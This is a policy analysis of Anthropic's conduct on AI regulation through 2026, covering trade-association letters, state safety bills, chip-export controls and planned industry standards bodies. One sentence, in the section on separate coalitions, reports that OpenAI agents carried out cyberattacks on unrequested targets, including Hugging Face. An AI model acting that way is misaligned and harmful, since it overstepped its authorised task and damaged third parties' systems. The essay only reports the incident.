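Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run and modify a copy. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration was considering restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

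On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open weights spread access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledged that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. But they argued that openness might still be one of the best routes to safety, because more people could find flaws and defenders could use the same tools as attackers. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

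The letter's first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google had joined by the time PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories. An August version has more than 200 names, including Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. Anthropic declined to join its peers, but it was not contradicting an association, because neither TechNet nor ITI signed.

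An open letter, unlike an association's letter, lists only the companies that agreed to sign it. As more companies signed, the missing ones became more noticeable. While three leading developers were absent, an observer could attribute this to slow legal review. Once only one was left, its absence looked like a position, and reporters asked about it.

Critics commented publicly before Anthropic did. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noted that in June, when the government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the company had made much the same case as the letter.

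Amodei replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to organise.

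He proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keeping powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China
- acting against industrial-scale distillation
- testing every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether its weights were open or closed

The reply is more informative than a refusal to sign would have been, because it separates what Anthropic accepts from what it disputes. An outsider could compare it with the letter claim by claim. But it came after three days of criticism, so Amodei was partly defending the company's reputation. The first two measures would also hold back competitors, which raises a broader question about Anthropic's motives. The exchange was about what the administration might do by executive action, not about a bill. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, observed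 that the company was by then alone in nearly every dispute over AI policy and still the world's most valuable start-up, so its isolation had evidently not driven investors away.

### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts Senate included frontier AI rules in a larger economic development bill. A large developer would have to hire independent evaluators to assess its models for catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as Illinois requires audits. The proposal could set a new standard for state regulation, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

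Anthropic supported the bill, along with safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project. When the Senate passed its version, Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state government relations, wrote on X that it "raises the bar on AI safety" while leaving room for innovation. OpenAI and Google opposed the AI provisions. In letters to legislators in August, OpenAI recommended a requirement like the one in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country.

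On 3 September 2026 the bill was before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions. The committee could drop the AI provisions and still pass the rest of the bill. PYMNTS's summary of The Information's report described the split as one between companies and did not mention any association's position.

### Departures by other developers

OpenAI's support for Illinois SB 315 is the best candidate for a comparable break by another company with its associations. Nine months after urging the federal government to stop states from regulating AI, OpenAI backed a state law that required annual audits. This went against the associations' general preference for federal rules, but it clearly counts as dissent only if one of OpenAI's associations opposed SB 315 itself.

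OpenAI also recommended the Illinois law to Massachusetts, using a law it had endorsed to argue against a stricter one. The law's supporters may not have expected this. OpenAI may sincerely believe that annual audits are enough and that states should have matching rules, or it may have supported a moderate bill in one state to prevent a stricter one in the next. Its endorsement in Illinois fits both explanations, so its conduct in a state without a moderate option would be better evidence of its motives.

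Other members dissented less clearly. BSA appears to have opposed SB 53 outright, and its members Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign on to that position. Microsoft described itself as neutral on SB 1047. Neither company publicly supported either bill, so they kept some distance from the opposition without contradicting it. Google and Meta either sided with the associations or stayed silent in each of the state disputes.

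### What the timing reveals

An endorsement of a bill is hardest to fake while the bill's outcome is undecided, because an insincere developer would risk helping to pass a law it does not want.

| Dispute | When Anthropic took a public position | What was still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 21 August 2024 | Both the final votes and the governor's decision |
| Federal moratorium | 5 June 2025 | The Senate's vote |
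| SB 53 | 8 September 2025 | The final votes, which looked safe, and the governor's decision |
| Illinois SB 315 | Before it passed in May 2026 | The votes and the governor's decision, with broad support |
| Preemption | 10 June 2026 | Everything, including the text |
| Massachusetts | When the Senate passed its version | Whether the AI provisions would survive |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late, judging by the bill's chances of becoming law at the time. The Senate had already passed it 37–0, and an Assembly committee had approved it 10–0. The main doubt was whether Newsom would sign it, and he had less reason to object than in 2024 because the bill followed the advice of his own experts.

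Anthropic also waited to endorse the bill until Wiener had removed the audits and cut the penalties. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several campaign groups in its summary of supporters, but not Anthropic. In its response to the expert group's draft report, the company had already praised transparency rules in general, calling transparency a "low-cost, high-impact" way to learn about a new technology. Had it endorsed the bill in July, it would have been supporting a tougher law, and its name might have made the audits harder to remove. It did not ask for the audits to be restored when it suggested improvements in September.

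The final version of SB 53 also required Anthropic to do little that was new. Amodei told KQED that the disclosures were something the company "actually already does". The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. An insincere developer could therefore have endorsed the bill with little to lose.

The other large developers did not endorse SB 53, even though Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. If supporting the bill would have demanded so little of them, their reluctance needs explaining. They may have objected to state regulation on principle, valued their standing in the associations, or feared that the bill would lead to further regulation, as the oil companies did when they resisted a modest methane rule. That last fear would have been justified. Within ten months Illinois had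 passed a law modelled partly on California's that added annual audits, and Massachusetts was considering evaluations every four months. For a developer that disliked regulation, the drawbacks of SB 53 included the laws it made easier to propose, so Anthropic's endorsement was a stronger signal than the bill's own provisions suggest.

Massachusetts is the better test. Anthropic took its position there while the outcome was in doubt, and the duty went beyond what the law elsewhere required of it. OpenAI had offered legislators a milder alternative that Anthropic had endorsed in Illinois, so a developer that only wanted credit for supporting regulation could have recommended the Illinois model too.

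## Leaving an association or never joining

For two years Anthropic publicly disagreed with its associations but kept paying dues. In September 2026 it left ITI over three bills meant to keep American AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. No other frontier developer appears to have left a broad association over a named policy, so most conclusions about leaving in this industry rest on one case.

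### The letter and the resignation

The bills' supporters wanted them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is very likely to become law, and opponents have to get the measure removed to stop it. By mid-July the Senate's managers planned to include all three bills in their package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

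The terms changed during negotiations. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described them as they stood in early December:

| Bill | What it would do | Companies it would mainly restrict |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nvidia and other chip designers |
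| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Chip sellers and their foreign customers |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines in China, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

The bills had support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backed both bills.

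ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to strip out all three bills, arguing that they would hurt American dominance in world markets. Legislators had already cut one period in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, but ITI called even that "an eternity". Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI the following week. An ITI spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic left because of the members' "broad consensus position" that the bills should not advance.

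Anthropic must have known ITI's view. ITI (2025) warned in September 2025 that burdensome limits on chip exports could hold back the spread of American AI technology, and Flynn criticised the Chip Security Act before the Senate in June 2026. Anthropic was a member by then and stayed through the summer, while ITI was supporting it in court. Anthropic may have argued inside the association during those months, or tolerated the disagreement until ITI tried to remove bills that were close to passing.

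### What became of the three bills

When Anthropic resigned, the bills could still have failed. The year before, Congress had dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the White House opposed the new bills too, although its officials had given technical help with the text.

Two months after the resignation, the outcome was still undecided. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described the measures as candidates for "possible inclusion". The allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy brought the bills far more attention than Anthropic's departure had. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributed the momentum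 in Congress to the scandal.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of 5 December the measures were not yet law, but they were much closer to it than in September.

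Nothing suggests that Anthropic's resignation caused this, and no other member appears to have followed it out of ITI. Google and OpenAI stayed, as did Nvidia, which had the most to lose from the bills. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* indicates how much Nvidia was prepared to spend to keep the Chinese market open.

### What the resignation tells an observer

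The resignation had strengths as a signal that Anthropic's earlier statements lacked. It was attributable to one company, concerned the text of particular bills, and came while their outcome was uncertain. ITI also confirmed the reason for it, which matters because ITI had no motive to make Anthropic look principled.

A company that leaves an association can later rejoin. But Anthropic would find it awkward to return while ITI still opposed the bills, and reporters who covered the departure would probably notice. Leaving also annoyed powerful companies. Nvidia, the main target of the AI OVERWATCH Act, is one of Anthropic's investors. A developer that only wanted to look tough on China could have endorsed the bills and kept its membership.

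Anthropic may have left ITI out of self-interest. It was in a legal fight with the Defense Department and needed allies in Congress, where many Republicans supported the bills. Leaving ITI could have earned their goodwill, but endorsing the bills would have earned much of it anyway, so this motive explains the endorsement better than it explains the resignation.

The larger limitation is that none of the bills would make a frontier developer test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident. Anthropic does connect chip controls with safety, and it had offered them in July as one alternative to banning open-weight models. But the bills' direct costs would fall on companies that sell chips and chip-making machines, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese rivals. Its views on exports are therefore only weak evidence of whether it would accept a strict law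 on catastrophic risk.

Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that a developer sincerely wants chip controls. Suppose also that 60% of developers that want chip controls would welcome a strict safety law, and 40% of the others would. Before the resignation, the observer should put the chance that this developer would welcome the safety law at 50%. If the resignation raises the first figure to 90%, the second becomes:

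*0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%*

The observer is now almost certain of the developer's position on chips, and has changed their estimate of its position on safety law by eight percentage points. Resigning over a safety bill would have changed the second estimate directly.

### Leaving ITI but not TechNet

Anthropic has had an opportunity to resign in that way. It does not seem to have left TechNet when the association opposed SB 1047 or SB 53, and no announcement or news report shows that it has left since. The evidence of its TechNet membership is old, so it might have let it lapse. A quiet lapse would have ended its financial support for TechNet's lobbying, but outsiders would have learned nothing from it.

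If Anthropic is still a member of TechNet, it left ITI over chip exports but stayed in an association that had opposed two safety bills. Perhaps it cares more about chips than about state safety laws, which would be an uncomfortable conclusion for a company that emphasises catastrophic risk. Another possible explanation is that a member has less reason to resign over lobbying that looks likely to fail. TechNet asked for amendments to SB 53, which became law anyway, whereas ITI asked Congress to delete the chip bills altogether, and a similar request had succeeded the year before.

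TechNet may also be harder to give up because of its work in the states, which have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI. A developer that supports some of those laws still has to track hundreds of other bills on tax, privacy and data centres.

These explanations predict different behaviour. If TechNet asked a legislature to repeal a safety law that Anthropic supported, and was likely to succeed, the case would closely resemble ITI's letter. Anthropic could resign again to show that it treats safety rules as seriously as chip controls. Staying would support the view that it cares more about chip controls.

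When a company leaves one association over a disagreement, observers can learn more from the memberships it keeps. Before September 2026, they could have assumed that Anthropic would stay in an association whatever it did, and that its membership revealed little about its views. Anthropic has now shown that it will leave over a serious enough disagreement. If it stays in an association that opposes a safety bill, observers can reasonably infer that this disagreement mattered less to it or that it valued the membership more.

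The same precedent could help Anthropic inside its other associations. Hirschman thought members argue more effectively when their threat to leave is believable, and the threat is more believable from a company that has resigned once than from one that never has. TechNet's staff might now consult Anthropic before writing about frontier safety, to avoid a second news story. The effect would wear off if Anthropic threatened to leave over every bill.

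### What a company gives up when it leaves

A company that leaves an association most obviously loses standing with its former colleagues, who have less reason to do it a favour, particularly if its departure embarrassed them in the press. For Anthropic, this loss matters mainly on issues where it still agrees with ITI, such as faster permits for energy projects and action against distillation. ITI will presumably keep lobbying for these, and Anthropic will benefit without paying, but it can no longer help decide which of them ITI puts first.

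A developer that leaves also loses information. Members hear which bills worry other companies, see draft letters and learn what compromises their competitors might accept. This helps even a member that disagrees with the association's position. If it knows why a cloud company objects to a safety bill, it can suggest an amendment that addresses the objection and keeps the bill's main duty. After leaving, it has to work out the objection from published letters or from legislators' staff. Anthropic can probably replace some of the information through TechNet, if it is still a member, and through its own lobbyists. A smaller developer with neither would lose much more.

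Allies in unrelated disputes are harder to replace. ITI supported Anthropic against the Defense Department, but it gave most of that help before Anthropic left.

Leaving ITI seems to have done Anthropic limited damage so far. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) set out CCIA's objections on the day the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, about two weeks after the company left ITI. CCIA is a separate organisation with its own reasons to worry about government contracts, so its reaction is weak evidence of ITI's. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court is a better test. If ITI supports the request alongside its earlier partners, leaving will have harmed Anthropic less than it might have feared.

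Finally, leaving harms the policy itself, because the people who write the association's letters no longer hear the objection. In the weighted-average example, one member's departure moves the association's position only a little, but it also changes what the association can truthfully say. ITI's claim that its membership was "aligned" against the chip bills would have been false while Anthropic was a member, and was at least closer to the truth after Anthropic left.

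One benefit of leaving is that Anthropic no longer helps fund ITI letters it disagrees with. Another is that ITI can no longer use Anthropic's name, as Flynn did when he cited Project Glasswing to senators.

### Whether associations change after members leave

A company might accept these drawbacks if leaving made the association reconsider, but the best-known precedent offers little reason to expect that. In autumn 2009, the utilities Pacific Gas & Electric, PNM Resources and Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate policy. Apple left soon afterwards, and Nike resigned from the board but remained a member.

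The Chamber still went to court in 2010 against the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and again in 2015 against President Obama's limits on power-station emissions. In 2017, Quartz reported in a headline that the Chamber was losing the support of the world's biggest companies. The article is listed in the bibliography of Lyon (2023), in *Corporate Political Responsibility and Climate*.

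In January 2021, more than eleven years after the resignations, the Chamber endorsed a market-based approach to cutting emissions. Democrats were then taking control of the White House and the Senate. The resignations may have encouraged the remaining members to keep pressing the Chamber, but the change of government explains the timing much better.

The French oil company Total left the American Petroleum Institute in January 2021, partly over the institute's support for weaker methane rules. Just two months later, the institute endorsed a price on carbon. But a new administration had also just arrived in this case, and the institute was already revising its positions to gain influence with it, so Total deserves less credit for the change than the timing suggests.

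ITI may go through something similar. There is no sign that it dropped its opposition to the chip bills in the three months after Anthropic left, but Nvidia, its most affected member, has started to adjust. Days before Scott's endorsement, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track its chips for government audits. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks suggested that Huang now supported restrictions that Nvidia had lobbied against. If ITI softens its position next year, the scandal and the likely passage of the bills will be better explanations than the loss of one member.

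Leaving is therefore an unreliable way for a developer to change an association. It works better for showing legislators where the developer stands. The companies that left the Chamber did at least achieve that, since nobody could still think the Chamber spoke for Apple on climate.

### Staying out from the start

A developer that never joins an association can support a safety bill without having to explain why a group it funds is trying to stop the same bill. It doesn't pay for letters it disagrees with, and journalists can't find its name on the membership list of an association that opposes the bill.

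A developer outside the association has no voice on its committees and no membership to threaten to end. It has some leverage only before it joins, because associations like to announce well-known recruits. The developer could make its membership conditional, for example on the association staying neutral on laws that apply only to frontier models, and an association eager for the recruit might agree. Once the developer has joined and the association has announced it, the developer has less to bargain with.

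The main weakness of staying out as a signal is that it involves no observable action. A resignation has a date and usually a reason, whereas a company that has never joined may disapprove of the association, want to save money or never have thought about it. DeepSeek presumably belongs to none of the American associations, and nobody takes this as support for American safety laws. Even a developer with a principled objection will get no credit for it unless it states the objection publicly, which requires little sacrifice.

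It is hard to find a frontier developer that clearly chose to leave a broad association or never join one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (a Canadian company that builds models for businesses) joined TechNet within a few rounds of new members. Google and Meta belonged to broad associations long before they sold chatbots. Elon Musk's company xAI is a possible exception, because Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024. But he does not seem to have linked his support to a decision about membership, and if xAI had turned down an association that opposed the bill, the refusal attracted no attention.

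How much a developer gives up by staying out also depends on its size. A young developer with two or three lobbyists could not follow a tenth of the state bills that TechNet works on, so refusing to join would be a real sacrifice, though few people would notice it. A developer with Anthropic's revenue can hire its own staff in the states that matter most to it. More people would notice its refusal, but they would have less reason to be impressed because it would be giving up less.

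## Separate coalitions of frontier developers

A developer that cannot persuade a broad association, and does not want to lobby alone, can remain a member and also work with the few companies in the same position. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and to broad associations at the same time, and in September 2026 the three were planning another joint body. These smaller groups are easier to organise than an association of 80 members, but so far they do different work from the broad associations.

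### Why a few companies can organise more easily

Olson, whose theory explains why large firms pay association dues, also thought small groups organise more easily than large ones. Members of a small group bargain less before they agree, and they notice when one of them stops contributing. If every pair of members had to settle its differences, a coalition of three would need three conversations, a coalition of six would need 15, and ITI's 80 members would need 3,160. With equal dues, a member that stops paying takes away a third of a three-member coalition's budget but only about 1% of an 80-member association's.

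Olson's other reason was that each member of a small group gets a larger share of whatever the group wins. This is true of a subsidy, which members must divide, but less true of a law. A rule that makes every frontier developer test its models is worth the same to a company that wants it whether two or twenty others want it too. For safety laws, small groups have an advantage mostly because agreement and monitoring are easier.

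Frontier developers also share risks that a publisher or a payroll-software company does not. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the code-sharing company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. An accident at one company could bring new rules or public anger on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, so each has reason to fear a rule that slows it more than its rivals.

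A small coalition represents less of the industry than a broad association does. TechNet's hundred or so members employ people in many more legislators' districts than three AI companies do, and a letter from them suggests that much of an industry agrees. But a position taken by a coalition of three is easier to attribute to each member, because none can easily blame it on the other two.

A separate coalition also gives up some legitimacy, because the companies that write the rules are the ones with the most to gain from them. A broad association is suspected of self-interest too, but its members include the frontier developers' customers and competitors, who would object to a rule that helped only the leaders.

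### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders wanted it to advance safety research, identify good practice, and share what they learned with governments and academics. Its first executive director was Chris Meserole, who had run an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, according to The Decoder. The Forum's early work included a paper on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

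The four founders and several philanthropic partners also committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety researchers. Even if the founders had paid the whole $10 million, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each, which an insincere developer could easily have afforded for the publicity.

Sharing information has become a larger part of the Forum's work. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities they found in their models. A developer that finds a way round its own safeguards can warn the others before criminals discover it. Members also exchange information about distillation, but this is weaker evidence that they worry about catastrophe, because it also protects their sales.

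OpenAI reportedly said when the Forum began that the Forum would not lobby governments. This described the founders' plans, and American tax law allows industry associations to lobby, so the members could change their minds. But they would struggle to agree on what to ask for. All six companies except Anthropic signed the open-weights letter in the summer of 2026.

The Forum's growth probably made lobbying harder. Meta and Amazon, both large developers, brought money and expertise and joined its exchange of warnings. But a joint letter in favour of a safety law would now need Meta's consent, or at least its silence, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed much less demanding ideas.

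### A standards authority modelled on the brokers' regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

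The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a safety standards body before Amodei published his September essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

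The companies had first wanted the government to take part. Drawing on The Information's reporting, Li Jia writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

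Li described a body with four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outside parties before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Some members doubted that the Center had the resources for increasingly complicated tests.

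The plan to turn promises into practices would reduce the vagueness that Wang and colleagues found in some of the White House commitments. Certified auditors could also check evidence that a company has good reason to keep private, such as how it protects its model weights.

The names under consideration suggest that the companies wanted credibility with both parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet contacted some people on the list. A respected outsider could make the body more independent, but its independence will depend more on who can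 appoint and dismiss the board than on who becomes chief executive.

The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by 5 December 2026, but their timetable gave them until early 2027.

### What the comparison with FINRA leaves out

FINRA has powers that the planned Authority would lack. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports on the Authority had not set out any enforcement powers.

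A voluntary body can punish members only up to what membership is worth to them, since they can resign to avoid a larger penalty. Suppose, hypothetically, that the body requires an extra month of testing that would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales, while membership is worth $50 million to the developer in reputation and access. The developer would do better to resign than to delay its release. A broker facing a similar requirement from FINRA would have to comply, because it cannot lawfully operate without FINRA membership.

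Membership would be worth more if large customers or insurers required certification, or if a law gave certified developers some protection in court. A legislature could also make the Authority's standards compulsory. Without any of these measures, joining would be a stronger signal than a general promise, because auditors could catch a breach, but a weaker signal than accepting a legal duty.

If all three leading developers joined an agreement on the same day, observers would learn little about any one of them, because sincere and insincere members would have done the same thing. Observers should learn more from how members behave afterwards, especially if an audit goes badly for one of them.

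### Objections from outside the group

The plan's critics want different things. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body. Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the industry, called talk of AI destroying humanity "irresponsible". Both men, however, wanted less new regulation, and a voluntary body could become the basis of a compulsory one.

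Others thought the plan required too little of the companies. Stan reported that Bill Gates considered self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

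Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller competitor, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they would protect. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere would prefer rules that suit a smaller company.

The Authority's planned scope gives his complaint some force. The working group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in its first round of assessments, but its standards could apply to them later if the Authority decided that their models had become capable enough. Companies that had no part in writing the standards could then have to meet them, and some people in the industry feared that this would keep competitors out.

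Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. In a hypothetical case, a standard that cost $20 million a year to meet would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one earning $200 million. The Authority could reduce this disadvantage by exempting less capable models, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving smaller developers seats on its board. Whether the three founders accept such terms would be useful evidence of their aims.

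Li reported a more basic doubt from one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which was that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution that may not solve the problem. The think tank CEPA made a similar complaint in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, calling the many competing efforts of governments and companies "a cacophony rather than solutions".

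The White House added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

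### From the G7 lunch to limits on capability

The heads of the three developers have also made proposals together, or in reply to one another, without forming an organization. On 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France, they called for an American-led coalition of governments to set rules for AI. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, to address the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to exclude China, according to a source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to agree on testing standards.

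Their agreement was easy to reach because it committed none of the companies to a text. The lunch was private, and only OpenAI briefed reporters on what its chief executive had said. The proposal also came days after the Trump administration had made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its most powerful models, which gave other governments reason to worry about relying on American technology. Gomez also attended the lunch, three months before he accused the largest laboratories of forming a cartel.

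Amodei's September essay made more specific proposals. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had started working with them by November. Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI systems could improve themselves, and control the pace of development.

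OpenAI's leaders then proposed their own limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as the common measure. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a call for laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up.

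Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, then over *N* words:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p)*

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A perplexity limit would forbid developers from going below an agreed figure until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Such a limit is appealing because any laboratory can compute perplexity on the same text with little computing power.

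Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so the limit might not restrict the most dangerous improvements.

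This exchange is better evidence than the June lunch because Kaplan released data that a competitor could use and identified a technical fault that outsiders can check. But OpenAI and Anthropic still had no common measure, and a developer that wanted to avoid limits could keep finding real faults in each proposed measure. Anthropic would commit itself to more by proposing an alternative measure and the figure at which it would stop.

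### Setting standards, sharing information and lobbying

Each of these bodies and proposals covers up to three kinds of work. Setting standards means deciding what a careful developer should do. Sharing information means telling other developers, or a government, about threats and incidents. Lobbying means asking public officials for a particular law or decision.

| Body or proposal | Sets standards | Shares information | Lobbies | Position in early December 2026 |
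|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Publishes good practice | Yes, among members | Said at its launch that it would not | Operating |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Yes, with certified auditors | Through incident reports | Not among its reported tasks | Planned for launch by early 2027 |
| June call for a coalition | Would leave this to governments | Would include cooperation on threats | The call was itself a request to governments | No coalition reported |
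| OpenAI's limits on capability | Yes, if laboratories agree | Would need common measurements | No | Under discussion |

A body that only sets standards and shares information cannot replace a trade association in a legislature. Because it takes no position on bills, it does not appear on a committee's list of supporters and opponents, as TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress do. A senator who received a letter from ITI opposing a bill would have no letter from the Frontier Model Forum supporting it.

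Standards can still influence laws indirectly. Legislators often lack the expertise to define a good safety test, and a bill that refers to an existing standard is easier to write and defend. Opponents of SB 1047 complained that nobody yet knew how to test for some of the dangers it covered. A working Authority would make that objection harder to sustain.

But standards could also give opponents of regulation a new argument. An association could tell a legislature that a law is unnecessary because the leading developers already submit to audits, much as NetChoice pointed to existing laws in Connecticut. Members of the Authority could prevent this by stating from the start that they also want a law. Anthropic could do so easily, since Amodei has published an outline of such a law. If the other members refused to join the statement, legislators would learn something about how those members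 saw the Authority's purpose.

### Whether the members could agree on a bill

If a lobbying coalition of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had required unanimity, it would have taken few positions on the state bills of the past three years. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed on only one of the main bills, Illinois SB 315, and Google did not publicly join them.

Agreement on a federal law looks more likely. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the main requirements of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 into federal law and then preempting state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had endorsed two of those three laws and accepts preemption if the federal law is rigorous. The two companies could probably write a joint letter in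 favour of federal audits.

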